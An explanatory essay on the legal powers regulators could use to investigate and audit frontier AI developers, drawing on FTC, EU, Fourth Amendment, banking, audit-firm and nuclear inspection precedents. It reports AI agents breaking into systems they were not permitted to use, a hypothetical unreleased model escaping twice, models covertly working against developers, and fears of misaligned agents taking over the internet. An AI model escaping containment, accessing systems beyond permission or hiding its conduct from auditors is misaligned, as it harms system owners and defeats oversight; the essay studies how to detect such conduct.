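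The company then has 20 days, or until the deadline for answering if that is sooner, to petition the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. The commissioners decide on the petition themselves. While it is pending, the company must still comply with the parts it has not challenged. Someone at the company must swear that it has handed over everything the demand covers, and must answer written questions under oath. Witnesses may bring a lawyer.

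If the company refuses, the FTC has to petition a federal district court because it cannot fine the company immediately. The judge applies the lenient tests from the salt and tax cases, and the company is in contempt of court only if it disobeys the judge's order. This delay protects the company but also gives a determined company time.

### Questions for a whole industry

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to file special reports about their business, conduct and management. The FTC can use this power for broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose (FTC, 2025). Companies must answer, and one that still hasn't done so 30 days after a notice of default owes a penalty for each further day of delay.

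The FTC has used this power on AI companies twice in recent years, without needing to suspect any of them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to report on investments and partnerships in AI. The commissioners voted three to none and gave the companies 45 days to respond, according to the FTC's announcement. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to report how they measured and monitored the chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, according to SiliconANGLE's *FTC questions OpenAI, Meta and others over child protections in AI companions* (2025). The orders could reach information that the companies had never published, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025).

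A study that begins without a suspect can still lead to an enforcement case. In *Morton Salt*, the Court allowed the FTC to use section 6(b) reports in enforcement as well as in general economic surveys, rejecting the companies' argument that only surveys were permitted. An agency can therefore question every company, compare the answers, and open a case against one whose answers look wrong.

A study's weakness is that the companies write the reports, so its value depends on the questions and on who must answer them. On 28 October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. It criticised its own 2024 study of the same subject for questioning consultancies instead of the businesses that set prices, and concluded that it had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions", as quoted in National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing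 and Compensation 6(b) Study*. A study of AI agents would fail in a similar way if it asked developers about released products but not internal deployment.

### The 2026 inquiries into AI laboratories

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). The day before, leading AI executives had signed an accord on self-regulation at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The FTC had opened the inquiry in the summer.

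On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed this but declined to comment further. According to Axios, each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed this demand too. As of 4 November the FTC had taken no formal action against either company and had given no date for the testimony.

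Much is unconfirmed:

- The FTC has not named the Anthropic executives. It has said that people at other AI companies received similar demands, but not whether OpenAI's executives did.
- The status of METR is unclear. Infobae lists it among the organisations under investigation, while Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a blog post that summarises the first television reports, mentions only a plan to request information from it.
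- The first reports did not identify the conduct that the FTC regards as possibly illegal.

The last gap matters because the FTC's authority depends on it. The FTC can act against practices that are deceptive, or that are likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. An AI agent that breaks into another company's server does not obviously do either. The request for marketing material suggests a possible answer, since a company that advertises safeguards it does not maintain may be deceiving its customers. An earlier FTC demand to OpenAI about ChatGPT also concentrated on advertising and public claims, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. So the FTC may well reach records of internal incidents, but would have to connect them to a promise or an injury.

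In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general also asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics, and the company said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). The legal instrument they used is unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to answer. On 14 October, the day of the FTC's demands, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It is also unconfirmed whether the lawsuit resulted from the June inquiry.

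### Surprise inspections in Europe

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, has more ways to investigate than the FTC does, and European courts expect it to have more suspicion before it uses the harsher ones.

The European Commission's mildest tool is a simple request for information, which a company may decline, although it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. The Commission can also issue a formal decision that obliges the company to answer, and may fine it up to 1% of its annual turnover for an incomplete or misleading reply. Even a formal request must explain what the Commission suspects. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled very long questionnaires to cement makers because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely. An American tax inspector, by contrast, does not have to give reasons.

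The European Commission's sector inquiries resemble section 6(b) studies. The Commission may examine a whole industry if prices, trade patterns or other circumstances suggest that competition is not working well, even if it has no reason to suspect any particular company.

The European Commission needs "sufficiently serious indications" of an infringement to carry out a surprise inspection of a company's offices. Three judgments show what this standard means in practice.

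In January 2009 inspectors visited Nexans, a French maker of electric cables, to look for evidence of a cartel. The decision ordering the inspection covered electric cables in general. The EU's General Court ruled in 2012 that the evidence justified suspicion only about high-voltage underwater and underground cables, and annulled the rest of the decision. By the same reasoning, a credible report about one AI model's escape would not justify inspecting the records of every model.

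The Deutsche Bahn case began in March 2011, when inspectors arrived at the German railway company to investigate how it priced electricity for trains. The European Commission had also told them beforehand about a separate complaint concerning freight terminals. They found documents on the terminals, which led to two further inspections. In 2015 the Court of Justice annulled both. It held that inspectors may follow up what they come across by chance, but may not arrive with a second target that the decision ordering the inspection leaves out. The Court also held that no judge has to approve an inspection beforehand, provided that courts can review it fully afterwards.

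In February 2017, European Commission inspectors visited two French supermarket groups, Intermarché and Casino. The Commission's suspicion rested mainly on interviews with the groups' suppliers, which officials had not recorded as the rules required. In its Intermarché judgment of March 2023, the Court of Justice therefore held that the Commission had lacked sufficiently serious indications, and annulled the inspection decisions. An audit body that learns of an escape in a phone call from a worried engineer could lose its whole investigation if nobody makes a proper record of the call.

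Inspections are unannounced because people destroy evidence. In 2024 the European Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances, an American company, €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages with a competitor during an inspection. An AI developer's logs are as easy to delete as those messages.

### An easy start with little force

The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions. She may open an inquiry on her own initiative whenever she finds grounds for one, even without a complaint, a victim or a suspicion of illegality. The institutions must give her the information she asks for, but she cannot order them to change anything. She can make recommendations and, if an institution ignores them, report it to the European Parliament.

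In June 2023 the *Adriana*, a fishing boat crowded with migrants, sank off Greece, and hundreds of people died. The next month Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry into the role of Frontex, the EU's border agency. She obtained Frontex's internal documents and reported in February 2024 that it had offered help but the Greek authorities had not replied. She could not examine the Greek coastguard because her mandate did not cover national authorities.

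The European Ombudsman's conclusions are not binding, even on the institutions within her mandate. In 2022 she found maladministration in how the European Commission handled a journalist's request for text messages between its president and the head of Pfizer. The Commission still did not release any messages. A court issued a binding ruling against the refusal only in May 2025, after The New York Times sued.

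An AI ombudsman with these powers would be easy to create, since a company has less to fear from an investigator who can only make recommendations. It could start an inquiry based on a rumour. But the law requires EU institutions to give the European Ombudsman information, and without a similar duty a private developer could refuse to answer.

### Does more intrusion require more suspicion?

Put together, these powers form a rough scale.

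| Power | What the authority needs | Who approves it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| FTC section 6(b) order | No suspected violation | FTC commissioners |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Reason to believe that the recipient may have relevant information | One commissioner, under a resolution |
| EU request for information in a competition case | A suspected infringement, clearly explained | European Commission |
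| EU surprise inspection of offices | Sufficiently serious indications of an infringement | European Commission |
| EU inspection of a manager's home | Reasonable suspicion that evidence of a serious infringement is there | A national judge |
| American criminal search | Probable cause | A judge |

The scale makes sense as a bargain between an authority and a company. Answering a written question takes the company some time, but a raid disrupts its work and damages its reputation, so the authority should have a better reason for a raid.

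But some powers do not require more suspicion as investigations become more serious or intrusive. A grand jury can demand documents without meeting any threshold of suspicion, even though its investigation may lead to prison sentences. In the United States, the suspicion required is also almost the same for every power short of entering a building. The FTC can call executives to testify under oath on the same showing it needs to demand a single memo, and answering 50 pages of demands may cost a company far more than a short inspection would.

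In the clearest exception, the European Commission opened a sector inquiry into medicines in January 2008 with surprise inspections at several drug companies, and announced that it did not suspect any of them of wrongdoing. It was worried because fewer new drugs were reaching the market and generic versions seemed to arrive late. It chose inspections because it thought companies might withhold or destroy information. The rules on sector inquiries allow surprise inspections of companies, but not of private homes.

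These exceptions suggest that intrusiveness is only part of the explanation. A company can contest a written demand before it hands anything over, so a judge can correct a mistake in time. It has no such chance with a surprise entry, and requiring suspicion in advance provides some of the protection that an objection would otherwise provide. American law therefore treats physical inspections separately, and an inspector usually needs a warrant if the owner refuses entry. The drug inspections show that a risk of lost evidence can sometimes replace suspicion of a particular company.

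Remote access to a developer's systems falls between a letter requesting information and an on-site inspection. An auditor who can search live logs remotely doesn't enter a building, but may read more in an afternoon than inspectors could carry away, and the company cannot object to each search in advance. A legislature that creates this power should probably treat it more like an inspection than like a letter.

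### Where the first suspicion would come from

The hypothetical developer, whose unreleased model escaped twice without harming anyone, would have little legal protection against a well-drafted demand for records from an American agency. Under the *Morton Salt* test, the agency would not need to know about the escapes. A request for all the company's logs might be too broad, as the request for all of American Tobacco's letters was. But an agency with authority over the subject could ask for records of every time in the past year that an AI agent reached a system it had no permission to use. That request would be definite and relevant, and it would uncover both escapes.

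The FTC would find authority the harder condition to meet, because no consumer has used the model. It might rely on the developer's public safety policy, if that policy promises to keep models contained. A body with a statute written for AI would not need to rely on such a promise.

The larger obstacle is practical, because an agency with limited staff has to choose whom to question, and nothing distinguishes this developer from a careful one. Investigators have been short of money before. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's account in *Oklahoma Press*, the wage administrator wanted to inspect every workplace routinely, but Congress paid only for spot checks of a quarter of them and for visits where somebody had complained.

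Infobae reports that the FTC's inquiry followed a series of incidents that became public from July onwards. The two companies known to have received its demands, Anthropic and OpenAI, had disclosed embarrassing facts about themselves. A developer that fixed its faults and told nobody gave the FTC no comparable reason to send it a demand. If investigators regularly start with the most candid companies, companies will learn to disclose less.

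A first suspicion could still arise if one of the engineers talked, if the owner of a system that the model reached noticed an odd login and traced it, if a cloud provider saw unusual traffic, or if an investigator questioning a second laboratory heard about the first. The White House task force that the FTC's chairman co-chairs has also ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Axios. But Infobae cites a report by Ars Technica that Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed some of these notices. This developer's managers also may not count an escape they have fixed as an incident.

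An investigator could also base suspicion on findings at other companies. METR found misbehaving agents at all four companies it examined, so it is reasonable to suspect that others have them too. In Europe, that would probably not be a sufficiently serious indication against one particular company, because the court in Nexans matched the evidence closely to each product. But it would be enough for a sector inquiry in Europe or a section 6(b) study in the United States.

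An industry-wide order suits the hypothetical case best of the tools in this model. Every developer, including those that nobody suspects, would have to answer the same precise question about unauthorised access. The order should also stop the company from routinely deleting the logs, because lawyers advise recipients to preserve their records as soon as an order arrives. The managers would then have to disclose the escapes or commit a crime by lying to a federal agency. But they would decide which events matched the question, and nobody outside the company could check an answer of "none", as with a regular reporting duty.

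## When may an auditor examine a company it does not suspect?

An auditor must look at the logs to check a developer's answer of "none", and needs a right to do so without first suspecting that the answer is false. American fire officers, mine inspectors and bank examiners already have such a right. The Constitution permits this as long as a law or a plan limits the inspectors' discretion over whom they visit and what they look at.

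### A warrant without suspicion

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and requires probable cause for a warrant. For a criminal search, police need facts that point to evidence in a particular place. If housing inspectors needed the same, they could rarely make routine visits.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered inspections without suspicion in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). During a routine annual inspection of a San Francisco apartment building, the manager told an inspector that Roland Camara was living on the ground floor, which the permit did not allow. Camara repeatedly refused to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Court held that he could insist on a warrant, but that a judge could issue one without evidence about the particular home. The building only has to fall under a reasonable standard for inspecting the area, based for instance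 on the time since the last inspection or the type of building.

Justice Byron White's best argument was that a city that waited for evidence of faulty wiring would miss much of it, because it is invisible from the street and even the people who live with it may not notice it. An unreleased AI model is similarly hidden. White also thought that housing inspections invaded privacy only a little, because they were impersonal and did not aim to find evidence of crime. That argument is weaker for an AI audit, since an auditor who reads a developer's logs may see customers' conversations and engineers' messages.

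On the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court applied the rule to a locked warehouse whose owner had turned away a fire inspector. Businesses therefore have the same protection as homes, at least in areas they do not open to the public.

*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) concerned an inspection that began without a complaint. An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, came to a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. When the owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained, the inspector said no, the firm had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow refused to let him in without a warrant, and the Supreme Court agreed that OSHA needed one. But the Court said OSHA could get a warrant just by showing that it had chosen the firm under a general plan based on neutral factors, such as the number of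 workers in each industry and how often the agency wanted to inspect.

A neutral plan protects a company from an official with a grudge, because the official has to explain to a judge why the company was chosen, using criteria that would apply to any company. OSHA could, for example, rank industries by injury rate and pick workplaces at random from the most dangerous ones.

An AI audit body could easily satisfy this requirement, because there are so few frontier developers that its plan could list them all, with dates. Inspectors would still have discretion over which models to examine and which weeks of logs to open, so the plan should cover those choices too.

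### Closely regulated businesses

Inspectors need no warrant in a few closely regulated industries. The Supreme Court reasons that anyone who enters such a business has accepted frequent inspection and can expect little privacy.

The leading case is *New York v. Burger* (1987). Five police officers visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn under a state law on vehicle dismantlers and asked for his licence and his record of vehicles. He had neither. They searched the yard and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for inspections without a warrant:

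- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the trade.
- The regulation would not work if inspectors had to get warrants, for instance because owners would hide the evidence first.
- The statute does a warrant's job by telling owners that inspections will happen, defining what inspectors may examine and limiting their discretion over time and place.

The Court read the exception much more narrowly in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The Court struck the ordinance down by five votes to four because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they had to comply. The majority said the Court had treated only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Hotels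 did not qualify, although cities had licensed and inspected them for generations.

Police can still get hotel registers without much difficulty after Patel. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena without probable cause, and can guard the register while the hotelier goes to a judge. An AI audit law could likewise let the auditor freeze a developer's logs as soon as the auditor requests them, then give the developer a few days to object.

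### Would frontier AI qualify?

A new industry can qualify. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about a stone quarry, the Supreme Court said that a test based only on how long an industry has been regulated would be absurd, because it would exclude new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power. The majority in *Patel* also asked whether a business poses a clear and significant risk to the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described such a risk from AI in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

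The arguments against treating frontier developers as closely regulated are stronger for now. American regulation of these developers consists mainly of some state laws and a voluntary accord. Hotels faced far more regulation than this, and the Court still did not consider them closely regulated. Surprise is also less necessary when a company can preserve electronic records on request. And much of a developer's work is ordinary software engineering, which poses no special risk.

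A licensing statute with detailed safety rules could make frontier AI a closely regulated industry. Even without such a statute, an audit body could use a subpoena, which the company may contest, or a warrant based on a neutral inspection plan. Closely regulated status would mostly let the audit body act faster and without warning, so a legislature doesn't need to establish it before creating routine examinations.

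### Bank examiners

Federal law requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for well-run banks with less than $3 billion in assets. The date alone triggers the examination. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work all year, many in offices inside the bank.

Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, the quality of its loans, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market prices. They may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. When they find a weakness, they usually tell the board what to fix and by when, in a written "matter requiring attention". A more serious failure can lead to a formal order or a fine.

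Almost all of this is confidential, and a bank may not publish its own rating. Secrecy encourages managers to be frank and prevents a bad rating from starting a run on the bank. But it also prevents depositors, investors and journalists from telling whether examiners are doing their job.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on 10 March 2023 after customers withdrew about $42 billion in a day, is the standard example of what can go wrong. Its parent's assets had roughly tripled in two years, to $211 billion at the end of 2021, and the bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. A review published seven weeks after the failure by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, found that examiners had noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding about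 it until November 2022. When the bank collapsed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as its peers.

Barr put most of the blame on the bank's managers, but he also criticised his own institution's supervisors for not understanding how vulnerable the bank was becoming and not forcing it to fix the problems they did see. Although examiners needed no suspicion to enter the bank, staff described pressure to collect more evidence before they acted on what they found.

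### Inspectors of audit firms

After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. This threshold is easy to apply and prevents favouritism. An AI law could similarly base inspections on training compute or the number of agents a company runs internally.

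PCAOB inspectors review some of a firm's audits but do not repeat them. They choose most because the audit looks risky and some at random, and they concentrate on the difficult parts of each. The firm has no say in the selection. Inspectors read the working papers, interview the staff who did the work, and review the firm's system of quality control. A firm that refuses to cooperate can lose its registration, and with it the right to audit listed companies.

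Two features of the PCAOB system would be useful for AI. Auditors must complete each file within a few weeks of signing their report and keep it for seven years, and they may add to it later only with a dated explanation. The evidence therefore already exists in a fixed form when inspectors arrive. The PCAOB also publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, without naming the clients, but it publishes criticism of a firm's quality control only if the firm fails to fix the problem within a year. The threat of publication gives the firm a reason to act that banks lack, because findings about them stay confidential.

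The system depends on firms not knowing which files inspectors will choose. From 2015 to 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of planned inspections from people at the PCAOB, one of whom hoped for a job at KPMG. They improved the files for those audits before inspectors could see them. A KPMG partner reported the scheme, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Foreign governments can also obstruct inspections. China kept PCAOB inspectors out of audit firms there for more than a decade and let them in only in 2022, after Congress had threatened to ban trading in the shares of those firms' clients.

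### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at American nuclear power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Most plants have at least two inspectors. They are there every working day, so no event has to trigger their work. They visit the control room, watch maintenance and tests, and read the log in which staff record faults. Every plant gets the same basic inspections, and a plant that performs badly gets more.

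The federal rule on access is short enough to copy into an AI statute. A plant must give a resident inspector immediate access, "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual security and safety checks. It must also provide a free office. Its staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

The NRC moves inspectors to another site after at most seven years, so that they do not grow too close to the people they watch. It also publishes its inspection reports, apart from security matters.

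In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the pressure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that inspectors had known about acid deposits but had not recognised how serious they were. The plant's operator later admitted that its staff had misled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and paid $28 million. The inspectors saw the deposits because they were permanently stationed at the plant, but they lacked the expertise to interpret them and relied too much on what the company told them.

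### Wills's case for supervision

The best-developed proposal for supervising AI developers is modelled on bank examination. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Peter Wills defines supervision as officials' power to obtain information outside any formal investigation, combined with discretion over how to respond to it.

Wills proposes that the legislature prohibit certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. Developers would send regular reports. Supervisors could ask for more information, sit in on internal meetings and monitor how a company uses models it has not yet announced. At first they would mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, demand changes or withdraw a licence.

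He argues that this suits AI because nobody yet knows which rules to write. The technology changes quickly, many of the worst risks are still speculative, and developers know far more than governments. A supervisor can tighten the rules after it has learned more.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the article behind that summary, Wills argues that supervision should be used in any field only if no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

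The first condition is the hardest to satisfy. Wills argues convincingly that a regulator needs to see inside a developer, since a reporting duty leaves the company to describe its own conduct. But a regulator could do this with much less discretion than he proposes. PCAOB inspectors work to a schedule, compare files with written standards and report what they find. They cannot hold up a client's business because something worries them. An audit body could start that way, but somebody would still have to act on its findings. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 findings that nobody had made it resolve.

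Wills accepts most of the standard objections. Supervisors with wide discretion may act arbitrarily, and companies may not know how to comply. They may overreach and hold back useful products, or extend their remit over time. He replies that the law should confine supervision to the most capable developers and the gravest risks. That would limit which companies supervisors could treat unfairly, but would not restrict the ways they could do so.

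Supervision also costs money. AI companies pay staff far more than governments do, but Wills hopes that a sense of public purpose and real authority will attract good people. A levy on the companies would help cover the other costs. Regulated companies already pay most of the cost of the NRC and of examining national banks, but they did not choose these regulators and cannot dismiss them.

Wills fears capture, in which officials defer to an industry whose staff know more than they do and which might hire them next. The KPMG affair is an extreme case. Rotating officials between companies and imposing cooling-off periods make capture less likely, although an industry with half a dozen companies has few places to rotate to. Supervisors who hold developers' secrets would also attract hackers, so an audit body may do better to read sensitive files on the developer's premises than to take copies.

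### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators embed in banks. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies also pledged to work with an external auditor or evaluator, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the accord's steps as voluntary.

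Evaluators had asked for this kind of access because they usually saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a company that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

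Anthropic and OpenAI then negotiated with the evaluators over what the evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over this, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced the first result on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six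 METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Other evaluators get less access, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and the company Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

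Apollo Research explains its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce explains its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Both sets of terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Arrangement | Size or length | Subject | Limits on publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and company practices | Narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | Reuters |
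| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what staff say, or Apollo must establish it independently | Apollo Research, Mowshowitz |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Redactions; no results about internal-only models | Transluce |

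Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal chat messages. OpenAI had recently fired Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for two outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen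 the arrangements.

No law required OpenAI to do this, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full report, including anything missing from the public version. Still, an engineer who wants to report something awkward is unlikely to use a process that involves their employer.

The size of the audit team is another limit. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. He works for a security vendor, but the investigation of the July attack supports his point. The outside investigators had six days on site at OpenAI and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own, according to Mother Jones'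 *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

The comparison with bank supervisors is weakest on who controls the examiners. A bank can't choose its examiners, pay them directly or dismiss them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

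Illinois has legislated for annual audits, but Anthropic and OpenAI admitted these evaluators by agreement, so either company can end their access, subject to its contracts. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, and OpenAI could decline to renew them, although it and Transluce intend a fuller assessment in early 2027. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory and included them in the legislative proposals he published on 30 November.

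### Finding the two escapes

The hypothetical developer's unreleased model escaped twice. Under any of the three public regimes, an auditor could lawfully enter the developer without having heard of either escape, but the regimes differ in how likely the auditor would be to discover the escapes.

An annual examination like those banks undergo might come ten months after the second escape. By then the company could have deleted the logs, unless the law also required it to keep them, as audit firms must keep their files.

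If an inspector sampled test runs, as the PCAOB samples audits, the findings would depend heavily on how the inspector chose the sample. If the developer ran 400 tests in those two months and the inspector picked 20 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the two escapes would be just under 10%. But staff had shut down both runs, so an inspector who asked for every run that ended early would probably find both.

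A resident inspector would have the best chance. An inspector who read the fault log every morning would see the second entry a few weeks after the first, but would have to recognise that two engineering problems that had been fixed might be signs of the same unresolved safety problem. The inspectors at Davis-Besse failed to connect their clues in this way. Managers might leave the escapes out of the log, so the inspector would need to read the monitoring system's raw alerts as well.

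Evaluators working under the terms METR had at Anthropic could probably find the escapes and publish them. They could not publish results about this model under Transluce's terms, because the model is internal-only. But this developer does not have to invite any evaluators in.

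## What can the European Commission examine without a complaint?

Until August 2026, the European Commission also needed a developer's invitation to examine a model. That spring it wanted access to Mythos, the Anthropic model that had set off a debate about AI and cybersecurity. By May its officials had held "four to five meetings" with the company and still had no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative. A Commission spokesman said the Anthropic talks would ideally end the same way, but would not say whether the Commission had asked for access to Mythos.

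On 2 August the Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models took effect. Providers, the Act's term for developers, had already had duties under it for a year. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists these duties. Every provider must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on its model, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations.

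The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. The office can start without a complaint, and it can use most of its powers without suspecting anyone.

### Written questions and expert alerts

The Commission's mildest power is to request information in writing. Under *Article 91* of the Act, it can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information the Commission wants, the deadline and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer.

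Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission appears to need no purpose beyond checking compliance, so it could ask every provider the same question. In a competition case, it would have to explain what it suspected. The Commission often starts with a gentler step, technical discussions with providers, which it describes in its answers to common questions about the Act as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The AI Office began holding these discussions in 2025.

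A warning can also come from the scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under the Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group. According to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of members must agree to an alert, and the panel must set out the facts and its reasons.

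Under this arrangement, experts raise the alarm instead of victims. They are better placed than most outsiders to recognise a dangerous capability, but they still have to hear about it. They can collect information themselves, and they can ask the Commission to request information from a provider on their behalf. They have to justify such a request, which they would struggle to do for an escape that nobody had mentioned to them.

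### Evaluations without an alert

The AI Office can also test a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation, after the AI Office has consulted a board of member-state representatives, for either of two purposes:

- to check whether a provider complies, if the answers to written requests are insufficient
- to investigate EU-level risks from models with systemic risk, "in particular following a qualified alert from the scientific panel"

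The words "in particular" make an alert from the expert panel the leading example of a reason to investigate, but not a requirement. Summaries of the Act can easily miss this. For example, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes evaluations as available when information is insufficient or when the panel issues an alert. If those were the only routes, the AI Office could not investigate a new kind of risk until it had received poor answers to its questions or a majority of the experts had voted for an alert.

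The preamble supports the broader reading. According to the European Commission's *Recital 162*, the AI Office should be able to investigate possible infringements on its own initiative, after its monitoring, or when national authorities ask. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles that create powers, but recitals do not create powers themselves.

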